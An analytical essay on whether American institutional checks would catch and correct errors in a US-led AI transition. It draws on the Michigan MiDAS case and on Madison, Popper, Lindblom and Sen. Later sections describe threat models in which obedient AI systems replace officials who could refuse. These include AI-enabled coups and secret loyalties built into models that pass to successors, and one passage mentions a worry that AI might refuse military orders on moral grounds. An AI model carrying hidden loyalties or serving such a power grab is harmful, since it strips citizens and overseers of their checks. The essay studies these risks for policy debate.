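# Would American checks and balances correct mistakes in a US-led AI transition?

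## What it means for a country to correct its mistakes

Some people argue that the United States should lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because free societies find and fix their errors. The former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes this view in Stanford Engineering's podcast interview *The future of emerging technologies*. Others reply that AI may weaken whatever makes free societies correct themselves. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought whose views Qureshi reports, doubts that checks which developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* traces much of citizens' influence to the disruption they can cause by refusing to cooperate.

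### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and the state as deeply as the industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) uses the term for AI that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Its more detailed definition includes AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also includes AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half the world's wages. Lastly, it includes surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology powerful enough to drive the transition itself. Because the definition depends on AI's effect on the world, transformative AI need not be "artificial general intelligence", which usually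 means a machine that matches people at every intellectual task.

In a US-led AI transition, developers build the leading systems on the way to transformative AI in the United States and under its law. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a common reason for caring where this happens, which is that the political system where the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for its use. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead over Chinese laboratories at several months or more, and thought that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could extend it to one to two years. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has a stake in the policy.

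Institutional pluralism is the division of power among many bodies that do not answer to one another, such as states, courts, legislatures, newspapers, firms and associations. A check is any person or body that can expose, delay, block or reverse a decision by those in power. When power is divided, some checks come from rivalry. Tocqueville, who travelled through the country in 1831, observed in *Democracy in America* that corrupt or incapable American officials had no lasting interest in common, and that one official's ambition helped to expose another.

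### Five steps, and one error that went through them

Self-correction is a society noticing its own serious mistake, changing course and repairing the harm without outside force. It takes five steps:

1. Detection: someone notices the mistake.
2. Attribution: the public, or an official, learns who caused it.
3. Decision: a body with authority resolves to change course.
4. Compliance: those in power do what that body decided.
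5. Repair: people can still undo the harm.

If any one of the five steps fails, the mistake or its damage remains. If a country completes each step 90 percent of the time, given that it has completed the earlier ones, it completes all five about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Delays at each step also add up, and people keep suffering the harm in the meantime.

An error at Michigan's unemployment office shows the steps at an everyday scale. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports and issued fraud findings. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette calls its objectives reasonable. The agency wanted to pay only people entitled to benefits, handle claims faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third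 of its staff. The old system had required a person to review an accusation, but MiDAS could issue one without any review. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The mistakes were detected largely by people outside the agency. Lawyers for the unemployed noticed a surge in appeals and saw many of the accusations fail when the cases were heard. One of them, Steve Gray, told the public broadcaster Michigan Public (2015) that fraud cases had jumped at about the time the agency started using the software. The agency recorded more than 26,000 cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Its managers saw the same jump as a success. Charette recounts that the agency's coffers grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year, and that it defended MiDAS against internal warnings.

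Someone had to show that the software was at fault, because more fraud findings could have meant more fraud. The lawyers discovered that a large number of the accusations came from MiDAS alone. Some were based on missing or corrupt data, and some were against people who had never received benefits. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) adds that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the accusations. The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, sued the agency, as Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* reported in April 2015. That July, an investigation by a local newspaper, Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed*, brought the matter to wider public attention.

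The agency could have stopped at any point. It gave up purely automated findings in September 2015, under pressure from the federal government and from lawsuits, and apologised in January 2017. For the five months between the Sugar Law Center's suit and the September decision, people outside the agency knew what was wrong while the software kept issuing findings. A review later found that 85 percent of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were false, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. Charette reports these rates, which imply about 44,000 false findings in all. Carr puts the system's error rate at 93 percent. The 44 percent rate is more troubling for anyone who expects that having a person somewhere in the process is enough to prevent such errors.

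Compliance took longer than the decision. The agency returned the money it had seized but resisted paying damages, arguing first that the claimants had sued too late and then that Michigan's constitution gave them no right to damages. Dana Nessel had condemned the agency's "egregious act" while campaigning for attorney general in 2018, but once in office she appealed the case to the state's highest court (Michigan Public, 2022). The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The Michigan Attorney General announced the final settlement in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), with payment of $20 million due in early 2024. The plaintiffs, about 3,000 people by Carr's count, had waited nearly nine years.

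Grant Bauserman, for whom the case is named, had been entitled to his benefits. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. At the end of September 2015 it declared its findings void, and then returned the money.

A refund repaired a good part of the harm for him, but others had lost more than money. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, told Michigan Public (2020) that 1,100 families had filed for bankruptcy after false accusations, and she disputed the state's assertion that it had repaid everyone in full. Some people lost their homes. Nessel conceded in a statement carried by Fox News that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced". Michigan corrected its mistake slowly, and for some families the first four steps succeeded but the last one failed.

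### What each check contributes

A step is more reliable when several checks can serve it, because only one of them has to work. Two watchdogs that each catch half of all errors will together catch three quarters, if their failures are independent.

Federalism, the division of authority between the national government and the states, helps with detection and decision. An error in one state is easier to notice when compared with what other states do, and it does less damage than the same error made nationally. One government can also press another to act. In the Michigan case, the director of a law clinic complained to the US labor department in 2015, according to The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016), and federal pressure helped to end the automated findings. Separate governments can still make similar errors at the same time. Carr names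 Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho as states that had comparable problems.

Independent courts matter most for decision and compliance. A judge whom the government cannot dismiss can order it to stop or to pay. The majority in the Michigan Supreme Court reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is no right at all, so judges may award damages where neither the constitution nor the legislature has provided another adequate route. But courts act only when somebody sues, and they can be slow or disagree. An appeals court ruled against the claimants in 2017 because they had missed a deadline, and two years passed before the higher court allowed most of the named plaintiffs to continue.

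A free press helps mainly with attribution. Reporters can publish what an agency would rather keep quiet, and can connect hundreds of private grievances to one cause. They have no power to give orders, so their reporting has an effect only if voters, judges or officials respond to it.

Elections affect both decision and compliance, since officials who may lose their posts have a reason to change course and voters can replace those who refuse. Tocqueville thought American officials were more likely to misuse their power but noted that they held it for less time. Michigan's record is mixed. Governor Gretchen Whitmer began replacing the agency's leadership in 2021 in response to public outcry and pressure from legislators, but Nessel, who had won office as a critic of the agency, kept defending it in court.

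Civil society means voluntary organisations independent of the state, such as charities, unions, professional bodies and law clinics. They are often the first to detect a mistake because the people it hurts come to them for help, and they have the lawyers and the patience to take a complaint to a body with authority. They also supply people who know what went wrong, as when Gray later became director of the agency, a post he resigned in 2020.

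All five are weakest at the repair step. Courts can award money and legislatures can fund compensation, but whether anyone can undo a harm depends mostly on the kind of harm and how early it stopped.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who praise American self-correction often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the United States sometimes corrects its mistakes. Michigan's refunds and settlement support that claim, and a small number of similar cases would establish it.

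American examples alone cannot prove that the United States corrects mistakes better than China. Proving it also requires evidence of how Chinese institutions handle errors of similar size, including errors that never become public.

The claim that the United States corrects mistakes well enough for transformative AI is much stronger than the claim that it corrects them better than China. A country could do better than China at all five steps and still take nine years to correct an error that becomes irreversible in two. Whether it corrects mistakes well enough depends on how fast they would do their damage, how much of the damage would be permanent, and whether the checks would still work once AI had changed the government they restrain.

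Tocqueville kept these questions apart better than many later admirers of America's ability to correct its mistakes. He wrote that the great privilege of the Americans was "being able to repair the faults they may commit". He thought a democracy was more likely to make mistakes than a monarch or a body of nobles, but also more likely to recover once it had acknowledged them. But he added that a democracy learns the truth only by experience, and that many nations may perish while they wait for the consequences of their mistakes. He assumed a community that could survive bad laws long enough to change them. Shortly after praising the Americans' ability to repair their faults, he described Native American nations that had already died out. He blamed their own failure to accept a remedy and left out the role of American policy. Neither assigning the blame more accurately nor changing the policy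 could have brought those nations back.

### Why it matters to the argument about slowing down

People often object to slowing AI development because China would take the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed AI safety regulation because he saw Chinese dominance as "the single greatest risk of AI". Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race to justify exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The strength of this objection depends partly on whether Americans would catch and reverse their own errors. If they would, haste does relatively little harm, and Rice accordingly favours light regulation. If they would not, moving faster adds mistakes that nobody corrects, and a slower pace might give the five steps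 time to finish. An American lead could then still be preferable to a Chinese one, but it would be worth less and justify fewer risks. The race may also weaken correction directly. Anthropic warns that governments in a neck-and-neck contest could become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind, which would be a failure of decision even if everyone had seen the problem. In May 2026 it proposed remedying this with a wider American lead, won largely by restricting China's access to chips.

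## The case that American institutions correct mistakes

Condoleezza Rice expects some things to go wrong with AI. In a November 2025 interview with Stanford Engineering, she described the United States as being in a race against time. She said, "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy," because Congress would hold hearings and reporters would investigate. She predicted that Chinese officials would hide their mistakes and lie about them, as she believes they did with COVID. She gave this as one of her reasons for preferring light regulation.

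Rice did not explain why hearings and reporting should lead anyone to correct mistakes. Political thinkers have offered explanations since the Constitution was new, and these make her position much stronger.

### Rivals who watch one another

In *The Federalist 10*, which a New York newspaper printed in November 1787, James Madison, one of the Constitution's main framers, warned, "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." He worried most about faction, meaning a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the community's lasting good. Removing the causes of faction would mean abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he looked for ways to control its effects. Voters could defeat a minority faction at the polls, but he relied on the country's size to control a majority faction. In a large republic with many interests,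 a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others, and people who do share one find it harder to act together. He added that people who know their purpose is unjust distrust one another, and that this distrust grows with the number of people whose agreement they need.

Three months later, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison turned to the internal structure of government. He wanted the officials of each branch to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He still considered elections the main control on government and called the rest "auxiliary precautions". The states and the federal government would restrain each other, and each would be divided internally. None of this depends on virtue. Tocqueville later observed such rivalry among American officials.

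Madison mostly explained how to stop a bad decision, while the philosopher Karl Popper was more interested in what people can do after choosing badly. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) wrote that theorists from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He proposed asking instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He did not think majorities were usually right, and he doubted that anyone could write a constitution that prevents mistakes.

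Popper thought the threat of dismissal improves governments even when voters do not carry it out. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), he wrote that any government that people can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, and that it loses this incentive once it knows they cannot easily remove it. A party that loses two or three elections in a row may also search frantically for new ideas, which Popper considered healthy.

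These two mechanisms interfere with each other. Popper wanted voters to know whom to blame. He opposed proportional representation because it leads to coalitions, in which every party can blame its partners for what it did. Madison's design also spreads responsibility. When a president, two chambers of Congress, several courts and fifty states have all had a part in a policy, voters have similar trouble deciding whom to blame. Additional checks make it more likely that somebody will object to a mistake, but they can also make it harder for voters to punish the people responsible.

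### Mistakes that nobody foresaw

Well-meaning governments also make mistakes, because nobody can foresee everything a large policy will do. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons required by the federal budget, which then came to about $70 billion and filled a 2,000-page document. He thought officials coped by considering small departures from existing policy and ignoring many important consequences. That would be reckless if they governed alone, but other people care about the consequences one official ignores and push back.

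Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Its participants need not share goals or even recognise a common problem. They may simply adapt to what others have done, or they may avoid provoking one another, bargain, threaten and form alliances.

He gave the example of a president who plans a large highway programme for defence, traffic and economic development. The planners ignore the profits of existing toll roads, the homes they will destroy and much else. The toll-road authorities and the states speak up when the plan reaches Congress, and other groups press the officials who carry it out. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are driving on Sundays, and they can look for ways to combat the habit without ever connecting it to the highways.

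This may be the optimists' best argument, because AI is so hard to predict. A central planner would have to guess in advance what AI will damage. In a pluralist country, nurses, teachers, musicians, bankers and generals can each notice damage to the thing they know best, and they all have some way to complain. Lindblom even valued conflict between the president and Congress, within limits. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) judged that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning had held up well. The case for relying on mutual adjustment instead is a separate theory, and Lindblom offered its main claims as hypotheses for others to study.

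Lindblom also acknowledged its weaknesses. If officials neglect a value, people may not act to protect it until a decade later, when the danger to it has become clear. That delay does little harm if each policy differs only slightly from the one before, as Lindblom assumed, but an AI system could transform an industry in far less time. A group that can hold up a decision may also use that power to protect an injustice. Lindblom suspected that opponents of desegregation had done this, and that the need to keep everyone's consent had perhaps turned into blackmail.

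### Trying things in one state first

Federalism lets Americans try a policy in one place before the whole country adopts it. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic statement of this idea in his 1932 Supreme Court dissent in *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, where he wrote that a brave state may "serve as a laboratory" and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can then copy what works and avoid what fails.

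The experiment Brandeis defended was a 1925 Oklahoma law that declared ice-making a public business and required a licence to enter it. A state commission could refuse the licence if existing plants already met the need. The New State Ice Company, which had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City, sued to stop a newcomer named Liebmann from building a plant without a licence. The majority of the justices, whose opinion appears in LSU Law's *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*, sided with Liebmann. They thought the law fostered monopoly, and they refused to excuse an arbitrary restriction because the state called it experimental. Brandeis would have upheld the law and let Oklahoma's legislators judge whether their remedy was wise. He was defending a state's right to regulate, so his dissent is a poor argument for leaving AI companies alone.

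Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment not put the rest of the country at risk also matters more for AI than for ice. A badly run ice plant in Oklahoma City could do little harm in Ohio, but a company can train an AI model in one state and release it in all fifty on the same day. If that state lets the company skip safety tests, people in every state are exposed to the risk. A state that tries out a new safety rule comes closer to what Brandeis had in mind, although a large state's rule may change what companies offer elsewhere.

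The majority's opinion also offers optimists some support. The justices cited a case in which the Court had stopped a state from experimenting with censorship, so one check, the courts, had protected another, the press. No court has overruled the majority's decision, but later rulings gave legislatures broad power to regulate and left it with little effect. If Brandeis was right, the courts eventually corrected their own mistake.

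### Famine and the press

The best-known evidence that free institutions correct deadly mistakes comes from famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He explained that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make one (quoted in Myhrvold-Hanssen, *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, 2003).

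India was Sen's main example. Its last substantial famine, in Bengal, came only four years before British rule ended, as ThePrint recounts. Sen thought public criticism and parliamentary pressure would have prevented colonial officials from thinking about the famine as they did. India was still very poor after independence, so wealth does not obviously explain why it has had no substantial famine since.

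Myhrvold-Hanssen disputes Sen's claim by citing the Bihar famine of 1966–67, which struck India nearly two decades after independence. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a substantial famine, and Sen's claim becomes less impressive if its defenders exclude every apparent counterexample.

Dan Banik, who has studied starvation in India, accepts most of what Sen says, which makes his objection more damaging. In a press article that Kituuka (2010) reposted, Banik agrees that India has had no large-scale loss of life from famine since 1947, but he says that many food crises have killed large numbers of people without turning into famines. Officials respond well to a highly visible threat of famine, less well to starvation in isolated areas, which few people see, and worst to chronic malnutrition. The same article attributes India's huge food stocks to the power of the farm lobby.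 This is mutual adjustment of the kind Lindblom described, and hungry villagers failed to make themselves heard in it as organised farmers did.

In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess used data from 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992 to test whether governments with higher newspaper circulation in their states increased food distribution and disaster relief more when harvests fell or floods damaged crops. After a 10 percent drop in food production, a state with median newspaper circulation raised its public food distribution by about 1 percent, while a state at the 75th percentile raised it by about 2.3 percent. Because all these states held elections, comparing them is a better way to judge the effect of the press than comparing democracies with dictatorships. But the study was not an experiment, so states with high newspaper circulation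 may differ from the others in ways that also affect relief.

James Snyder and David Strömberg found something similar in the United States. Energetic politicians attract reporters, so it is hard to tell whether coverage makes politicians work harder. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010) addresses this problem by using the poor fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts. If most of a newspaper's readers live in one district, its editors have good reason to cover that district's representative, but if the readers live in five districts, each representative gets less attention. The fit has little to do with how hard a representative works, so it creates differences in coverage that are close to random.

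Where the fit was poor, voters were less likely to know their representative's name and less able to say anything about the person. Their representatives testified less often at congressional hearings and broke less often with their party, and their districts received less federal money. This is good evidence for part of Rice's argument, since reporting does seem to change what members of Congress do. It also means her two examples of correction depend on each other, because members of Congress do less of the work that hearings require when reporters pay less attention.

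### Voters reward rescue more than prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who cares only about votes therefore has reason to neglect prevention and spend generously on relief.

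This does not contradict the Indian results. In both countries, elected governments responded to suffering that people could see. The American study adds that voters may give a government no credit for suffering it prevented, which is understandable because they never saw it. Popper's account of elections has the same bias. He thought voters were qualified to judge a government because they had lived under it and felt the results. That is a reasonable way to learn from mistakes a country can survive and reverse, but it gives politicians much less reason to prevent a permanent one.

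### How much protection several checks give

Optimists can admit all these weaknesses and still have a good argument, because they do not need any single check to be reliable. Suppose that five checks each catch a serious error only half the time and that their failures are independent. The probability that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so together they catch about 97 percent of serious errors. Few governments could match that with one excellent inspectorate, which somebody could also capture.

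The calculation depends heavily on independence. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one event that disables several safeguards at once, as when a flood drowns both a power station's main pumps and its backups. Suppose that in 40 percent of cases some shared cause disables all five checks, and that in the other 60 percent they work as before. The chance of catching an error is then 0.6 × 0.97, or about 58 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. They do show what matters most:

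| Number of checks | How often a shared cause disables all of them | Chance that at least one catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | 97% |
| 5 | 20% of cases | 78% |
| 5 | 40% of cases | 58% |
| 10 | 40% of cases | 60% |

When a shared cause can disable every check, doubling the number of checks from five to ten barely helps, but halving how often that cause occurs helps a great deal. A country that wants to correct mistakes better may therefore gain more by making its existing checks independent of one another than by creating another oversight board.

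Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Suppose one country has five independent checks, each of which catches half of all errors. Together they catch 97 percent. In a second country, the five checks are independent except that a single cause disables all of them 40 percent of the time. Each catches five errors in six when it is working, and therefore half of all errors overall (0.6 × 5/6), but together they catch only 60 percent. Anyone who studied the courts, the press and Congress separately would see no difference between the two countries. Long lists of occasions when an American court or newspaper did its job therefore cannot show which kind of country the United States is.

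To keep the branches independent, Madison wanted the members of each to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Ideally the people would choose all of them, "through channels, having no communication whatever with one another". He allowed an exception for judges because they need special qualifications and because he expected permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. He also wanted no branch to depend on another for its pay.

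Political parties are the most obvious threat to this design. Madison assumed that legislators would tie their ambitions to the legislature. But ambitious legislators who owe their seats to the president's supporters have a reason to keep quiet, and the same party may also have chosen many of the judges. Popper liked two-party systems, but he insisted that representatives owe their first duty to their constituents and should leave a party that interferes with it. Secrecy is another possible shared cause, since classifying an AI programme hides it from reporters, voters, most judges and most of Congress at once. A third is a belief that everyone holds, such as that any delay would let China win. How often such causes operate in practice is a question for research on democratic decline and recovery, and the 40 percent in the example is only a guess.

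### Whether the argument supports light regulation

Rice's preference for mistakes in a democracy compares two countries, and that comparison alone does not show that the United States should regulate lightly, as she prefers. A patient can prefer a hospital that investigates its errors and still want its surgeons to wash their hands. Rice needs a further premise, either that Americans can correct mistakes with so little difficulty or harm that prevention is unnecessary, or that prevention would make America lose its lead.

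The first premise is plausible for harms that people can see and reverse. Rice hopes that AI will help teachers tailor lessons to each pupil. If a tutoring program teaches fractions badly, pupils score poorly on tests, parents complain and the school cancels the contract. A rule that delayed every such program by a year could easily do more harm than the bad programs would. Hearings and reporting suit cases like this because little harm is done while people wait for them.

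These institutions are poorly suited to other cases. If the harm is hard to see, as with malnutrition in India, investigators may not know where to look. If it is irreversible, they may arrive too late to do more than document it. A developer that publishes a dangerous model, or lets thieves copy it, cannot get the copies back after a hearing. Past corrections have often taken years. In Michigan, a mild example of the problem, the unemployment office's refunds came too late for the families who had already gone bankrupt.

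Suppose light regulation doubled the number of serious errors in the earlier example from 100 to 200. With five independent checks, the number that nobody catches would rise from about 3 to about 6, which might be acceptable in exchange for faster progress. With the shared cause, it would rise from about 42 to about 84, a much larger increase to accept for the same progress.

Congress can hold hearings before anything has gone wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a hearing on why American AI must lead, at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn of a rogue AI army and Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise from the automation of AI research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that at a subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, one member worried that federal workers might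 be giving sensitive government data to chatbots, and another that AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. This foresight supports the optimists' case, but an early hearing prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and for Congress that usually means passing a law. Light regulation would rule out many of the laws that such hearings might recommend.

Rice also holds the second premise and seems to rely on it more. She told Stanford Engineering that rapid innovation is the only way to avoid surprises, because America's adversaries will not stop. She wants American models used all over the world, and regrets that the Chinese company Huawei got ahead in much of it with 5G networks. If strict rules let China take the lead, the mistakes would happen in a country where, on her account, nobody would expose them. She does accept some restrictions in advance, including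 export controls, which she would use for "what we can and what we must". Her objection to regulation therefore depends partly on how much delay a given rule would cause. If Anthropic's estimate of the American lead is right, a month-long safety test would shorten that lead but not end it.

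## The case that the checks depend on people who can refuse

A judge can order an agency to stop, but officials have to carry out the order. Reporters can publish a secret only if somebody who knows it talks to them, and a congressional hearing needs witnesses who saw something. Madison's rival institutions therefore all work because a government's orders pass through many people, some of whom will refuse. Lists of American checks usually leave this out. Officials, soldiers, employees and contractors can refuse by declining to carry out an order or by exposing it. If AI did their work and always obeyed, the courts, the press and Congress would all lose something they rely on at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure.

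### Why rulers need helpers

Étienne de La Boétie made this argument in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, probably in 1548, when he was a French student of about eighteen. He asked why a million people obey one man who may be weaker than any of them. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argued, so he must rely on his subjects to spy on and beat each other. He concluded that they could free themselves without attacking the tyrant: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

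La Boétie knew that people rarely resolve to do this, and late in the essay he explained that the people who could stop a tyrant also keep him in power, because they profit from his rule. By his account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and under the six hundred, six thousand more get provinces or finances to manage. In the end, almost as many people may gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty.

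Officials have often gone along with wrongs, and not only under tyrants. Americans carried out the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Managers at Michigan's unemployment office stood by their faulty software. Refusal is therefore an unreliable check. The best argument for it is that when a ruler needs many people's cooperation, there are many chances for someone to refuse.

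The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have only opinion to support them, because force is always on the side of the governed. He used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government serves the general interest, that its rulers have a right to power and that property rights deserve respect. He thought a ruler needed the support of at least the people with weapons. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

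Hume considered fear only a secondary support for a ruler's power, because one man's physical strength is so limited that nobody would fear a tyrant whom no one else obeyed. That was true of every ruler Hume could have known, but if AI gave a ruler enough weapons that needed no soldiers, people would have reason to fear him even if no one obeyed him.

In the twentieth century the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a theory of nonviolent struggle. Sharp listed six sources of a ruler's power in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990): authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills, the habits and beliefs that incline them to obey, material resources, and punishments. He argued that all six depend on cooperation, even punishment, because someone has to carry it out. Disobedience therefore thwarts a ruler more when more people disobey, when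 more institutions withhold their help, and when the ruler depends on them more.

Protest movements mostly try to increase the number of people and institutions that refuse to cooperate with a ruler. AI could reduce the ruler's dependence on them, and if the ruler no longer needed them at all, even a strike by the whole civil service would put no pressure on the government. Sharp also thought that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. AI weakens this link too, because software that can read one official's email can read everyone's with few extra staff.

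The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested part of the theory in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were also much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of those defections were probably a result of the campaign's success rather than a cause, since soldiers have good reason to desert a government they expect to fall. These campaigns mostly aimed to remove a government or drive out an occupier, which is very different from getting an American agency to admit a mistake.

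Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that Sharp's division between rulers and subjects fits a bureaucracy badly, because nearly everyone in one has both superiors and subordinates. Routine and the division of labour hold people in patterns that are hard to escape. Martin thought the theory worked best where there was an obvious oppressor. He also pointed out that people's ability to withdraw their support depends partly on technology. Telephones help resisters more than television does, because they let people talk to one another. Sharp counted communications among a ruler's material resources, so his theory can accommodate this point, but he did not analyse how a new technology might change who depends on whom.

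### One order and the people it passes through

Suppose that six weeks before an election, a president's chief of staff wants to freeze the bank accounts of groups that register voters in districts that oppose the president. Nobody has evidence that the groups committed a crime, and freezing the accounts would be illegal.

A White House lawyer has to find a legal basis for the order. She can refuse, or write a memorandum explaining why the order is unlawful, which investigators may find later. If she complies, the order goes to a department, where officials can ask for written confirmation, send the draft back for another review, or tell the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. Analysts then identify the groups from tax and bank records. They may be the first to notice that every group on the list works in the same few districts, and any of them can call a reporter. A contractor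 runs the database, and its lawyers may worry about a lawsuit. Finally, bank employees block the accounts and federal agents seize the groups' computers, and any of them can ask to see a court order.

Most of these people would not need unusual courage to refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives three reasons why subordinates resist. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president might prosecute those who obeyed, and people bring their own moral and political commitments to work. The fear of prosecution is strong only if the other party might win the next election, so refusal depends partly on elections, which are another check.

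People who can refuse also help the other checks work. A leak gives the press a story, a lawyer's memorandum gives Congress a document to demand, and a delay gives a judge time to act. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that insiders exposed, including the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. My Lai also shows how much wrong people will do under orders. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers there in March 1968, others covered it up, and the public did not learn of it until November 1969.

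### Replacing them one at a time

If an AI system does the lawyer's work, it can draft the best available defence of the order in a minute. It has no law licence to lose, and it won't write a dissenting memo unless someone has designed it to. Once AI does the analysts' work too, perhaps nobody sees the whole list of groups.

The government can run some AI models without help from the contractors that made them, so a contractor's objections would not always stop it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) points out that Meta cannot stop officials from using a model it has released openly. Companies that keep control of their models have more say, though how much is in dispute. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) recounts that a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department in March 2026.

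The agents who seize the computers would probably keep their jobs longest, since replacing them takes capable robots. But the chief of staff might not need the seizures, because freezing the groups' accounts could be enough to close the groups down before the election, and a bank's own software could freeze them. Orders that need only computers are therefore likely to lose their human checks early, so a country could lose many of the people who might have refused even if its army stayed entirely human.

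O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI systems in government will be built for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. These systems will also have to keep government secrets, so officials may give them the most controversial work. They add that AI may act too fast for courts to intervene, leaving injured citizens to seek remedies afterwards, which are hard to win against the federal government. They also warn that AI may act online without revealing that it belongs to the government, so if it hacked a rival politician, nobody could prove who was responsible.

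Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law or the constitution. He could do this gradually, in the name of efficiency, and each replacement would leave fewer people who could object to the next. They also worry that a developer might build a secret loyalty into a model, which could then pass it on by helping to train its successors.

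Congress could see an openly loyal AI workforce growing and refuse to fund it, but nobody would have that opportunity if the loyalty were hidden. Both plans require control over what an AI system is loyal to, which developers cannot yet achieve with complete reliability. This limit offers only partial protection, because a leader might settle for AI systems that are not completely reliable but are more obedient than human subordinates.

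### What a small chance of refusal is worth

Suppose 50 people must comply before an order takes effect. Each refuses 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and a single refusal is enough to stop the order. It then succeeds about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If AI takes over the work of 47 of them and always obeys, the order succeeds about 86 percent of the time (0.95³), even though the three remaining people are each as likely to refuse as before.

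The 8 percent figure overstates how reliably human officials would block an order, because a leader can often replace someone who refuses. If the leader can find one substitute for each post, an order fails only when two people in the same post refuse in turn, and it succeeds about 88 percent of the time. President Nixon got past two refusals this way in October 1973. His attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, the deputy attorney general also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. But the refusals were public, and the outcry helped force Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

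Exposure is harder for a leader to get around, because replacing an official doesn't take back what that official told a newspaper. If each of the 50 people has a 1 percent chance of exposing the order, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will. With three people, the chance is about 3 percent. So even if officials rarely block anything, having many of them makes it harder to keep wrongdoing secret.

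AI systems can refuse too, but copies of one model tend to make the same decision when they have the same information, so fifty copies may give hardly more protection than one. The table assumes that the copies always refuse or comply together.

| Who has to comply | How often each refuses | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, with no substitutes | 5% | 8% |
| 50 people, with one substitute for each post | 5% | 88% |
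| 3 people, with no substitutes | 5% | 86% |
| 50 copies of one model | 5% | 95% |
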